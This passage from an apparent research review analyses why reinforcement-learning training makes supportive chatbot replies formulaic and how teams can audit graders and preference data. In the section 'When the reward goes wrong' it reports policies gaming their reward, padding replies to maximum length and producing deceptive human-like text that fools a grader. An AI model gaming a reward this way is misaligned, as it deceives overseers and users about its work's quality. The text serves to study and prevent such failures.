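| Training | Expression | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| RL, separate graders for reasoning and reply | 63.1 | 81.5 |
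| RL, one combined grader | 64.9 | 87.0 |
| RL, combined grader with a penalty for redundancy | 76.9 | 88.2 |

Expression fell by 13 points with separate graders, about twice the gain in empathy, and by 11 points with the combined grader, about the same as the gain. The paper calls the fall slight, but it is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that a reward for support can reduce variety. The score is still only a judge's impression, and it doesn't distinguish repeated words from repeated tactics, or repetition within a conversation from repetition across seekers.

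The last row of the table looks like a success for the penalty, which divides a reply's reward r by two factors:

adjusted reward = r / [(1 + τ · s_group) · (1 + τ · s_history)]

Here s_group is the reply's average cosine similarity to the other candidates for the same message, and s_history is its average similarity to the earlier turns. The coefficient τ is close to 0 for very short replies and close to 1 otherwise, so a plain "goodbye" is not penalized. Suppose τ is 1 and two replies each score 3 points. A reply with similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 keeps 3/(1.8 × 1.5), or 1.11. A more distinctive reply, with similarities of 0.4 and 0.3, keeps 3/(1.4 × 1.3), or 1.65.

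When the total reward is negative, the published formula gives repetitive replies a higher score than equally bad distinctive ones. For example, two wrong reasoning steps and a reply worse than the reference give a total of −1. The formula divides this by a larger number when the reply is repetitive, so the repetitive reply gets −0.37 and the distinctive one −0.55. Subtracting a penalty instead of dividing would avoid this.

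The history term also covers the seeker's own messages. A reply that mentions the widower's two cups is more similar to what he wrote than a generic reply is, so the penalty may discourage the details that make support personal. Neither term compares replies to different people, so the penalty can't detect when the widower and the student get the same stock reply.

It's also unclear how much of the recovery came from the penalty. *COMPEER* defines the last variant by its redundancy penalty but attributes the recovery to a different measure, rewriting training dialogues to fit a range of personalities. Separate runs with each measure alone would show how much each contributed.

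### Scores, strategies and style

In RLVER, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios with a simulated user whose final emotion score was the reward. They compared GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that also limits the size of each update, and trained with and without a written reasoning step for each. On 100 new scenarios, the score rose from 13.3 to between 61.7 and 79.2 across the four setups. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so a phrase it happened to score highly would have raised both the reward and the test score.

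The authors plotted the emotion score on 30 test scenarios throughout training. They describe a "catastrophic collapse" in the PPO run without reasoning, which finished at 56.7, compared with 79.7 for the run with reasoning. The collapse is in reward, which doesn't measure how varied the replies are. A policy can keep a high score after its replies have all become identical, or may write more varied replies as its score drops.

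They also checked whether the policies earned reward just by writing more. For most of training, the GRPO policy with reasoning wrote shorter outputs than the one without reasoning and still reached a higher score, which counts against that explanation. They report no comparable check for stock phrases.

Another set of curves shows how often the model used each supportive strategy, as labelled by DeepSeek-V3. "Deep empathy", a group that includes restating the problem and inferring what the person has left unsaid, rose from 0.8 to 6.53 in the PPO run with reasoning, but only to 2.1 in the run without it. The paper describes these figures as shares of turns, which can't exceed 1, so they are probably uses per conversation. Advice stayed below about 1.1 in every run.

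A rising frequency is ambiguous because six uses of deep empathy in a ten-turn conversation might be six different observations about one person's life or the same sentence six times. The authors could learn more from the labels by calculating how often each strategy follows itself within a conversation. Because these were live exchanges between the policy and the simulated user, this would measure how much the policy repeats itself, which Zhan and colleagues' replays cannot show.

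The last set of curves plots each checkpoint on two axes, solution to empathy and structured to creative, each from −5 to 5. All four runs began near −4.5 on the first axis and moved towards empathy, and the two with reasoning reached about 4. The PPO run with reasoning also moved from −1.17 to 0.83 on the creative axis, which the paper presents as a gain in stylistic diversity. But each point describes a checkpoint's typical style, not how much its responses vary, so a policy that told every seeker the same inventive story would still be placed at the creative end.

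The claim most relevant to templates is that policies without reasoning drifted towards lines like "You're not alone". The paper gives no count for this, or for the matching claim that reasoning increased linguistic diversity. Even if both claims are true, reasoning may not be the cause, because only the prompt without reasoning told the model that friendly replies are usually brief and casual. Short replies have little room for specifics, so brevity alone might have made them more generic. The training objective also included a term to keep entropy up, and there was no run without it to show how much more the policies would have narrowed.

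### When the reward goes wrong

The clearest reward exploitation occurred in the runs that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Echo-N1*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a companion, using two graders that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The empathy grader awarded a point if the policy's reply beat a reference reply, and the human-likeness grader awarded one if the reply read as if a person had written it.

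For comparison, they fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a conventional reward model that outputs a single number, on the same empathy preferences. It chose the preferred reply in 98% of test pairs, compared with 93% for their own 32B grader. In reinforcement learning, though, it failed within a few steps, as replies grew to the maximum length and the reward rose with them. They attribute this to the preference data, in which the chosen replies were usually longer than the rejected ones.

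Scoring each reply against a reference delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, and replacing the continuous score with a simple win or loss also delayed it. With the reasoning grader, the reward climbed steadily without a sudden jump in length. That grader was used together with the human-likeness grader, which may have helped by giving lower scores to long, machine-like replies.

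Human-likeness was also hard to judge. With prompted frontier models as graders, the reward kept rising while the policy wrote increasingly strange text. A trained grader that saw each reply without its context identified human and machine text correctly 91% of the time, yet the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that ignored the logic of the conversation. Showing the grader the preceding turns fixed this well enough for training. But on a set of deceptive replies from an earlier failed run, the grader with context was right only 31% of the time, while the one without context was right 91% of the time. Accuracy on a fixed test was a poor predictor of how a grader would perform under optimisation.

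*Echo-N1*'s training curves show entropy, length and reward, but not how much the wording varied across replies or seekers. Entropy is the closest of these, since it measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. It rose and then fell in both the stable run and the run that collapsed into maximum-length replies, so the overall shape of its curve didn't distinguish them. Low entropy also doesn't identify a template, because it can be low whether the policy has one fixed reply for everyone or a different fixed reply for each person.

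### What more checkpoints would add

Zhan and colleagues compare starting models with finished ones and report no intermediate checkpoints. Their comparison shows that the quality-trained policies ended with longer replies and more tactics per turn, but not how these changes developed during training. Two very different runs could produce the same table. In one, replies reach 199 words within 50 updates while empathy is still climbing. In the other, empathy levels off at update 100 and replies keep growing until update 215. Stopping halfway would keep replies shorter without losing empathy in the second run, but stopping early wouldn't help in the first.

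The order in which changes appear can also help identify their cause. If a shared opening becomes more common as replies get longer, the grader may be rewarding long replies that happen to contain it. If the opening spreads only after length and reward have levelled off, that would suggest the optimiser is the cause instead. *COMPEER*'s remark about the later stages of training hints at this second pattern, and plotting repetition alongside reward would have tested it.

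Saving a checkpoint every 20 updates would give about ten intermediate points in a run like Zhan and colleagues'. Each checkpoint could answer the same held-out messages several times to measure phrase counts and per-prompt diversity, then hold full conversations with a simulated seeker to measure self-repetition. RLVER already had most of this setup, since it tested intermediate checkpoints in live simulated conversations. It would only have needed to compare the wording of the replies.

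A team that can't do extra sampling can still save the replies that training generates anyway, which requires only disk space. Over three passes through the data, each prompt gets three sets of eight replies. Comparing those sets would show whether replies to the same message, and to different messages, had grown more alike. Three measurements would show the trend only coarsely, and replies to training prompts may change more than replies to new ones would.

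## Auditing the grader and the preference data

A phrase may spread during training because the grader scores answers higher when they contain it, and the grader may do so because annotators chose answers with the phrase more often in its preference data. A team can check both explanations with its existing grader and data before starting another training run. One audit compares the grader's scores for matched answers with and without the phrase. The other counts how often annotators chose the answer that contained it.

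### Scoring matched answers

Reward uplift is how much higher a grader scores an answer with a given feature than a matched answer without it. To measure it for a phrase like "You're not alone in this", the team needs two versions of the same answer, one with the phrase and one without, because ordinary answers that contain the phrase also differ in length, quality and topic from those that don't.

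A language model can write the second version by adding the reassurance and trimming a few words elsewhere, so that the length and advice stay the same. But it often makes other changes too, such as smoothing a clumsy sentence, and the grader may reward the smoother text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a procedure called RATE. The model first rewrites the original answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The grader scores only the two rewrites.

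Suppose the original reply to the warehouse worker scores 1.0, the version with reassurance added scores 1.7, and the version with the reassurance removed again scores 1.5. The reassurance then accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.7 gain over the original, and the other 0.5 comes from the rewriting.

This correction is incomplete if the second rewrite improves the text further. The team can therefore also start from answers that already contain the phrase, remove it and then put it back. Any further improvement lowers the estimate when the second rewrite removes the phrase and raises it when the second rewrite restores the phrase, so averaging the two estimates cancels the effect.

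For a short fixed phrase, the team can skip the rewriting model and swap one sentence by hand. Three versions of the reply to the warehouse worker could differ only in that sentence, which would be "You're not alone in this", "Eleven years is a long time" or a neutral sentence of about the same length. The difference between the grader's scores for the first and third versions shows how much the reassurance adds to the score. Comparing the first with the second is more informative about templates, because it shows whether the grader scores a stock sentence higher than a warm one that fits only her.

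The size of the uplift matters as well as its direction, but OpenAI's goblin audit did not report the size. With unscaled rewards and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, an uplift of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the phrase by e², or about 7.4, which would raise its share from 20% to 65% at the optimum. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a team using it should compare the uplift with the spread of scores among several answers to the same message.

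A positive average uplift can be appropriate. "I'm so sorry for your loss" should raise the score of a reply to the widower. If it raises the score of a reply to the student just as much, the grader is rewarding the phrase regardless of the message. The team should therefore report uplift separately for messages where the phrase fits and messages where it doesn't.

Other graders need small changes to the procedure. A judge that compares two answers should see each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. A simulated user that scores a whole conversation may respond differently each time, so the team has to continue the conversation several times from each version and average the final scores.

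Uplift also helps interpret a positive covariance between a phrase and the reward. If the uplift is close to zero, the phrase is spreading alongside something else the grader rewards, such as length.

### Counting choices in the preference pairs

The data audit uses only mixed pairs, in which one answer has the phrase and the other lacks it. Suppose 10,000 pairs divide as follows:

| | Rejected answer has the phrase | Rejected answer lacks it |
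|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer has the phrase | 1,500 | 720 |
| Chosen answer lacks it | 480 | 7,300 |

The informative pairs are the 1,200 in which only one answer contains the phrase. Annotators chose that answer in 720 pairs and rejected it in 480, a preference of 60% with a 95% interval of about ±3 points. The same preference would look negligible in a comparison of how often the phrase occurs in all chosen answers (22.2%) and all rejected ones (19.8%).

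The 60% may still reflect something other than the phrase. A logistic regression can separate the two:

log-odds that annotators choose the first answer = a · Δphrase + b · Δlength + c · Δquality

Each Δ is the first answer's value minus the second's, so Δphrase is 1, 0 or −1. If answers with the phrase win 60% of comparisons, their log-odds of winning are 0.41. If they are also 40 words longer on average, and each extra 100 words adds 0.6 to the log-odds, length accounts for about 0.24 of that. The remaining 0.17 corresponds to a 54% win rate.

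Quality is harder to control for than length because someone has to rate it. The raters should see the answers with the phrase blanked out, or their opinion of the phrase will affect the quality score. If the score includes empathy, raters may count validation as empathy, and the regression would then subtract part of the preference the audit is meant to measure.

### Both audits together

Bharadwaj and colleagues audited graders and training data for the same features, so their study is a good example for a support team to follow. The features were length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote each answer twice. Four reward models scored the pairs. Two were based on Gemma and two on Llama, and all four were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. Three judges, Gemini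 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also chose between the versions.

Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Online workers judged four features, and the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions concerned language research and needed expertise.

The study reports a grader's skew, which is the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the feature, and its miscalibration, which is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. A grader can have the same skew as the human majority and still disagree with it. For example, each could prefer the flattering version in half the pairs and still disagree about every pair.

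The reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked structure about as much. The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people chose it in only 33.7%. The reward models chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%, so a grader can reject a feature in just over half of pairs and still favour it far more than people do. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. If the reward models and people had chosen independently at their respective jargon rates, they would have disagreed in 49% of pairs, so the reward models agreed with people on jargon no better than chance.

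Results for sycophancy depended on the type of grader. People and reward models both chose the more agreeable version in about 50% of pairs, but the three judges chose it in about 75–85%. A team that replaces its reward model with a judge should therefore repeat the audit.

None of the features was empathy. The closest was sycophancy, because the instruction for increasing it asked GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, much as supportive replies validate and paraphrase. But the questions expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and a judge that overvalues agreement with those opinions won't necessarily overvalue comfort for a widower.

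The human benchmark for sycophancy is also weak. Bharadwaj and colleagues count agreement as 1 when all three people chose the same answer and ⅔ when two did. Three people choosing at random would average 0.75, or somewhat less because participants could also declare a tie. Agreement was 0.74 for sycophancy, 0.72 for length and 0.86 for vagueness. The even split on sycophancy may therefore mean that people had no stable preference, and no grader can agree reliably with a majority that is close to random.

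The data audit covered 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. These rates come from raw counts, without the regression controls.

They also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with preferences. The average correlation was +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with human ones. Both averages come from the rewritten pairs, so −0.12 describes the people recruited for the study, not the annotators of the training data. The two groups differed sharply on jargon, which the training annotators slightly favoured and the recruited people rejected in about four out of five pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon was more noticeable when isolated in the rewritten pairs, whereas in ordinary answers it occurs with other features.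 If some of those features were good, annotators would have chosen answers containing jargon without liking the jargon.

They then trained the reward models further on new pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original choice. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little effect on a general benchmark. The changes in percentage points were:

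| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the results for vagueness and jargon clearly improved. This shows that about a thousand well-chosen pairs can change a grader's preferences, but not that the original pairs created them, since all four reward models had trained on the same collection. The method would also need care with supportive language, because the added feature always appears in the rejected answer, so a grader could learn to penalise condolences even when someone has died.

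### Reading the two results

For a given phrase, the two audits have four possible outcomes:

| Phrase favoured by | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Data and grader | The grader learned the preference from the pairs | Whether the grader exaggerates it, and whether people share it when only the phrase differs |
| Data only | The grader didn't learn the preference, or the regression missed something that accompanies the phrase | Other features of the answers that won |
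| Grader only | The preference comes from the grader's own starting model, or the pairs contain too few contrasts to reveal one | How many pairs differ in the phrase, and whether a grader built on another model agrees |
| Neither | The phrase spreads for another reason | The starting model, the optimiser, and features that occur with the phrase |

When the preference pairs and the grader both favour the phrase, their effect sizes are comparable, because a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss scores answers in log-odds, as does the regression. If the regression gives 0.17 and the grader's uplift is 0.2, the grader fits the pairs about as well as could be expected. If the uplift is 0.8, the grader's scores imply that people would choose the phrase 69% of the time instead of 54%. Some of the excess could come from the model the grader was built on, so replacing the pairs may not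 remove it.

The team can show people the same matched pairs that the grader scored. If people also choose the stock sentence over "Eleven years is a long time", the grader's preference accurately reflects their taste. That preference may still be undesirable, so the developer has to decide whether to follow it.

"Neither" should mean that the audits have ruled out an effect large enough to matter, not just that they failed to find one. At β = 0.1, an uplift of 0.1 is enough to raise a phrase's share from 20% to 40%, so an estimate of 0 ± 0.3 can't rule out the grader as a cause.

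### When both answers follow the template

The data audit fails if the chosen and rejected answers both contain the phrase in most pairs. If "your feelings are valid" appears in both answers in 95% of pairs, annotators can rarely vote against it, and the reward model learns little about it from those pairs. If annotators chose the answer with the phrase about half the time in the few remaining pairs, that may look reassuring, but it would reflect perhaps a few dozen choices.

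*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between measurable and expressed preferences. A preference is measurable if the two answers in a dataset's pairs differ on it, and expressed if that difference predicts which answer annotators chose. Which preferences are measurable depends on how the developer generated the answers. In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 models, answers differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. For Community Alignment, the developers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content.

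PsychoCounsel, the reward model in Zhan and colleagues' experiments, probably has this blind spot. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) describe its training data in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*. They collected 26,483 messages from people seeking counselling, and for each one drew four models at random from a pool of 20. They instructed each model to act as a professional psychotherapist. GPT-4o then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles: empathy, personal relevance, clarity, safety, encouraging self-exploration, supporting autonomy, and sensitivity to how ready the client is to change. When comparing two replies, they treated the one with the higher average rating as better.

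The definition of empathy in this list includes acknowledging and validating the client's feelings, so the scoring rules favoured validation. The principle of personal relevance should discourage stock replies, but GPT-4o rated each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect repetition across clients.

The training data included only pairs whose average ratings differed by at least one point, which left 34,329 pairs, about a quarter of all possible pairings. The threshold makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes pairs of similarly good replies, where wording might have made the difference. In the remaining pairs, an answer without a stock phrase may have been rated lower because it was poor in other ways.

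Two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92% and 85%. Reward models trained on the labels predicted those of held-out pairs with about 98% accuracy. The held-out pairs may have been easier, because they matched the best of four replies against the worst. Even so, the reward models seem to match GPT-4o's labels more closely than the therapists did. The therapists' check also can't reveal a shared template, because they judged which reply was better, not whether both were formulaic.

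In one of the paper's examples, a client describes fears of being poisoned. The chosen reply, from the team's trained model, contains "it sounds like you've been carrying a heavy burden". GPT-4o's rejected reply contains "It sounds like you've been going through a particularly difficult time". Both then ask about the client's other symptoms and propose looking for patterns or triggers. This pair comes from a test of the finished model, not from the training data, but it shows how a preference between two replies can provide almost no evidence about whether "it sounds like" is a good way to respond. Zhan and colleagues' larger policy opened its sample replies with a similar line after training with PsychoCounsel.

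By a rough calculation, about a quarter of the pairs contrast an answer that matches the whole template with one that doesn't. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, 83–90% of model answers counted as matching the longest pattern. If each answer in a pair independently has an 85% chance of matching, both match in 72% of pairs and only one does in about 26%. However, many of the answers without the template may come from the weakest of the 20 models.

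Pairing human answers with model answers creates more contrast. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for testing reward models on counselling conversations, treats the original counsellor's reply as chosen and a model's reply as rejected. Three licensed practitioners picked the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of 200 pairs. But in such data, phrases that models overuse will tend to appear in the rejected answers. Counting phrases in the chosen and rejected answers will therefore show a preference against them, even if practitioners disliked the models' replies for other reasons. A grader trained on these pairs could also learn to penalise anything that looks machine-written.

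The grader audit still works where the preference data has few contrasts, because the team writes the contrasts itself. It can compare a reply to the widower that opens by mentioning the two cups with one that opens with the usual apology, keeping the advice and length equal. The preference pairs barely constrain these scores, so they depend largely on what the grader's underlying model learned earlier. Before asking annotators for labels, the team should count how many contrasts the preference data contains for each phrase and tactic order. If there are too few, it can generate more varied answers while that is still easy.

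### Finding features nobody listed

Both audits need a phrase or feature to test. Movva and colleagues look for features without starting from a predefined list. They convert both answers in a pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents the difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model names each feature from examples, and a regression estimates its effect on annotators' choices after controlling for length.

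On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these features predicted choices with a score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a conventional reward model. The list is therefore incomplete, but it includes several features relevant to support:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
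| Community Alignment | Stresses practical steps over advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |

The first two rows show nearly opposite preferences, so a developer cannot rely on any large dataset to supply a general human preference for comfort over advice. The last row could matter for support because a grader trained on HH-RLHF, a collection meant to make assistants helpful and harmless, might discourage questions even when the supporter needs to know more.

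A preference can also depend on which prompts a dataset contains. Mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's win rate in Community Alignment by 34 points, although most annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. This was probably because sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked. Condolences could also lower an answer's win rate in a dataset about exams and job interviews, and a grader trained on that dataset might then mark them down in replies to bereaved people.

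With only 32 features per dataset, this method will usually miss a single phrase, so it is better for suggesting broad candidates that the team can then test with matched answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead compresses preference data into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* did.

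A related technique exposes the grader's side. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the reward is a weighted sum of sparse features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here zᵢ measures how strongly feature i is active and wᵢ is its weight. The grader learned its weights from the same Skywork data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined. One feature, which GPT-4o labelled "Guidance and support", has a positive weight of 0.00036. Text that activates it includes "Let's talk about it when you have some time. Take care!" and an offer to help with something else or just chat.

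This looks like a reward for stock closings, but the evidence is thin. A third example for the same feature is a sentence about storytelling techniques, so the label fits only loosely. Another closing line, inviting further questions, activates a feature labelled "Ethical considerations", whose weight is about twice as large. The grader reads its features only at the end of an answer, which may explain why closings are common among the examples. A positive weight also doesn't prove that adding a closing raises the score, because adding a sentence can change many features at once.

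The design makes the matched-answer audit more informative. After measuring how much a closing line raises the score, a team could list which features changed and how much each contributed. It could also set one weight to zero and rescore the answers without retraining. Zhang, Shi and colleagues tested a similar change, multiplying the weight of a safety feature. Scores rose for safe answers to safety questions and barely moved elsewhere. However, this kind of inspection works only on a grader built this way, and the explanation may not apply to the grader the team used in training.

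In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied what a policy learns from preference pairs. They froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small add-on that could only strengthen or weaken sparse features. In the smaller model, cancelling the add-on's changes to style features, such as formatting and punctuation, raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while cancelling its changes to features about ethics, safety and honesty raised it only to 2.63. The result shows that presentation can account for much of what preference training teaches, although the pairs were general instructions and style here doesn't mean comforting phrases.

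### Why annotators might favour stock wording

Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer the words that preference-trained models overuse. They had Llama write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes, scored each by how many overused words it contained, and selected 30 pairs that differed greatly in score but were nearly equal in length. They recruited 400 participants from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because companies often hire annotators in the Global South. After excluding careless responses, they had 4,039 choices.

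Participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their test treats the choices as independent, although each participant judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 judgements. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and pairs, but its reported p-value tests whether the preference rate differs from zero, rather than from 50%. The model's published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.13 when the rate is tested against 50%, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

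A preference this small would still matter if it were real. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. At β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of a feature appearing by 2.6, which raises it from 20% of answers to about 40%. The 52.4% figure applies to abstracts with many overused words, so the effect of any one word would be smaller.

Preferences may also reverse once people recognise a word as typical of AI. Evaluators chose the high-scoring version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data. Their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), also suggests that evaluators may treat "delve" differently from other overused words. People might likewise turn against "You're not alone", so preference pairs from 2023 could favour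 a phrase that tires readers in 2026.

Another possible cause is raters' liking for familiar text, known as typicality bias. Suppose the reward is an answer's real quality q plus a bonus for being likely under the starting model:

r = q + α · log π₀(y | x)

The optimal policy is then proportional to π₀^(1 + α/β) · exp(q/β). If α is 0.05 and β is 0.1, the exponent on π₀ is 1.5, so an answer that begins four times as likely as an equally good alternative ends up eight times as likely.

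A team can test for typicality bias by measuring each answer's log-probability under a base model and adding the difference between the two answers to the regression. Length has to stay in the regression, since each added word lowers a text's log-probability. If the coefficient for "You're not alone in this" falls to zero once the difference is included, annotators probably favour familiar wording, and banning the phrase would just shift the model to the next most familiar one. If the coefficient stays the same, annotators favour the phrase for reasons other than its familiarity.

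Typicality doesn't easily explain Juzek and Ward's result. They selected words that the preference-trained model uses much more than the base model does, so many of the words were rare before preference training. Juzek and Ward suggest instead that annotators skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as signs of quality. Annotators could treat "your feelings are completely valid" as a similar sign in supportive language, because someone with a hundred pairs to judge can recognise it as empathy without checking whether the rest of the reply addresses the person's problem.

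## Changing the grader or the data and training again

A phrase can raise the grader's score without becoming more common in training, because its frequency also depends on what else the policy can write. Suppose the starting model opens 20% of its replies to the widower with "You're not alone in this", 30% with a mention of the two cups and 50% with something neutral. Relative to the neutral opening, the grader scores the stock opening 0.2 higher and the cups opening 0.6 higher. An audit of the stock opening would show a positive uplift, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy uses it in only about 1% of replies and uses the cups opening in 98%.

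An audit can therefore identify only a possible cause of convergence. To test whether it is an actual cause, a team has to change it, train again from the same checkpoint and measure the difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues altered preference pairs and retrained their reward models. The remaining step is to train a policy using the retrained reward models as graders.

Changing several things at once also makes it harder to tell which change caused an effect. OpenAI removed the goblin reward and filtered the training data at the same time, and the two lines of Olmo 3 models differed in data, starting point and answer format.

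### A crossed design

A crossed design varies the preference data and the grader's base model separately. It uses two sets of preference pairs, the original and a version balanced so that the template is equally common in chosen and rejected answers. The team trains a reward model on each set from each of two base models, which gives four reward models. It then trains a policy with each reward model, using the same starting checkpoint, prompts and algorithm.

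Balancing the pairs by deleting wins at random can penalize the phrase. In the audit example, answers with the phrase won 720 mixed pairs and lost 480, but more than half of that advantage came from their greater length. Deleting 240 of the wins at random makes the phrase equally common in preferred and rejected answers, but it also cancels the advantage due to length. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would therefore score the phrase about 0.24 lower than an equally long alternative. The experiment would then compare a reward for the phrase with a penalty for it, which would overstate the effect of the data. To avoid this, the team can drop mixed pairs whose two answers differ greatly in length from both sets, then balance the wins among the rest. Both sets should end up the same size.

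The policy should come from a different model family than either grader. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, regardless of which preference data they were trained on. If one grader shared a base model with the policy, this bias would affect the comparison between graders.

Reward models can also differ in how widely they spread their scores, so the same β may push one policy much harder than another. The team should therefore save checkpoints often and compare the policies where each has moved equally far from the starting model, for example at a KL divergence of 5 nats per answer (the unit for natural logarithms). This leaves plenty of room for the template to spread. Raising its share from 30% to 80% requires a divergence of at least

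0.8 · log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53 nats

However, a grader that moves the policy twice as far in the same number of steps may produce a more formulaic final model, and a comparison at equal KL would not show this. The team should also report the shares at the end of training.

### A worked example

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers follow the template, and the four policies use it this often at equal KL:

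| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 80% | 70% |
| Balanced pairs | 55% | 35% |

The effects are:

data effect = [(80 − 55) + (70 − 35)]/2 = 30 points

grader effect = [(80 − 70) + (55 − 35)]/2 = 15 points

interaction = (80 − 55) − (70 − 35) = −10 points

The interaction means that the choice of grader matters more with the balanced pairs (20 points) than with the original ones (10 points). This would make sense if the original pairs pushed both reward models towards the template, while with the balanced pairs their scores depended more on what each base model had already learned. Christian and colleagues found something similar when they trained reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. More pairs narrowed the difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models, but it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it, and a Qwen-based model still differed from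 both even then. PsychoCounsel's training data has only about 34,000 pairs, so its base model could still matter.

Part of the interaction comes from measuring in percentages. Rewards act on log-odds, and on that scale the grader effect is 0.54 with the original pairs and 0.82 with the balanced ones. The ratio between them is 1.5, compared with 2 when the effects are measured in percentages.

The grader effect is a difference between two base models. Both could favour the template, in which case the 15 points would measure only how much more strongly A favours it. The two effects also don't add up to the total rise. With balanced pairs and grader B, the template is still 5 points more common than at the start, and explaining that requires further controls.

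### How many runs?

With one run per cell, any of these differences could be an accident of the random seed. Suppose repeated runs of the same cell have a standard deviation of 10 points. With n runs per cell, the standard error is 10/√n for the data and grader effects and 20/√n for the interaction. To have an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5% level, the team would need:

| Effect | Size | Runs per cell | Total runs |
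|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 30 points | 2 | 8 |
| Grader | 15 points | 5 | 20 |
| Interaction | 10 points | 32 | 128 |

Five runs per cell is a reasonable target, but it would give a 95% interval of about ±19 points for the interaction, so the team should treat the interaction as unknown. Nine runs per cell would be enough to detect the interaction if the standard deviation were only 5 points. A few pilot runs of one cell would give a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

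Every run should have its own reward model, trained with its own seed. If five policies shared one reward model, they would share its quirks, and the team could mistake these for an effect of the base model. Using the same prompt order in all four cells of a repetition reduces noise. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) kept more of the training constant in a study of random rewards, training two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers and rewards in each of 16 repetitions. The two versions still ended up with different results, so the starting checkpoint matters even when everything else is identical.

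### Controls

Each control replaces one part of the training process:

| Control | What it would mean if the template still spread |
|---|---|
| Constant reward | Something other than the reward is changing the policy |
| Random reward | Optimisation can spread the template without a preference for it |
| Best of n answers, no training | The grader's choices are enough, without any change to the weights |
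| DPO on the same pairs | A separate reward model isn't necessary |
| A judge that never saw the pairs | These particular pairs aren't necessary |
| A different starting model | The template doesn't depend on the first model's habits |

With GRPO, a constant reward causes no update by itself, because every answer scores its group's average. Any change in the model must come from another part of training, such as an entropy bonus.

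A random reward still changes the model, because some answers score above average by luck. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained an OLMo 3 model with random rewards on two sets of prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts, the policy's entropy rose and its performance collapsed on every test. With 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly and accuracy on school arithmetic dropped from 86% to about 32%, but other abilities largely survived. The two sets differ in both size and range of topics, so it's unclear which mattered more. Prompts about personal difficulties also cover a fairly narrow range, so a random reward might make supportive answers somewhat more uniform. The random-reward control therefore has to use the same prompts as the main runs.

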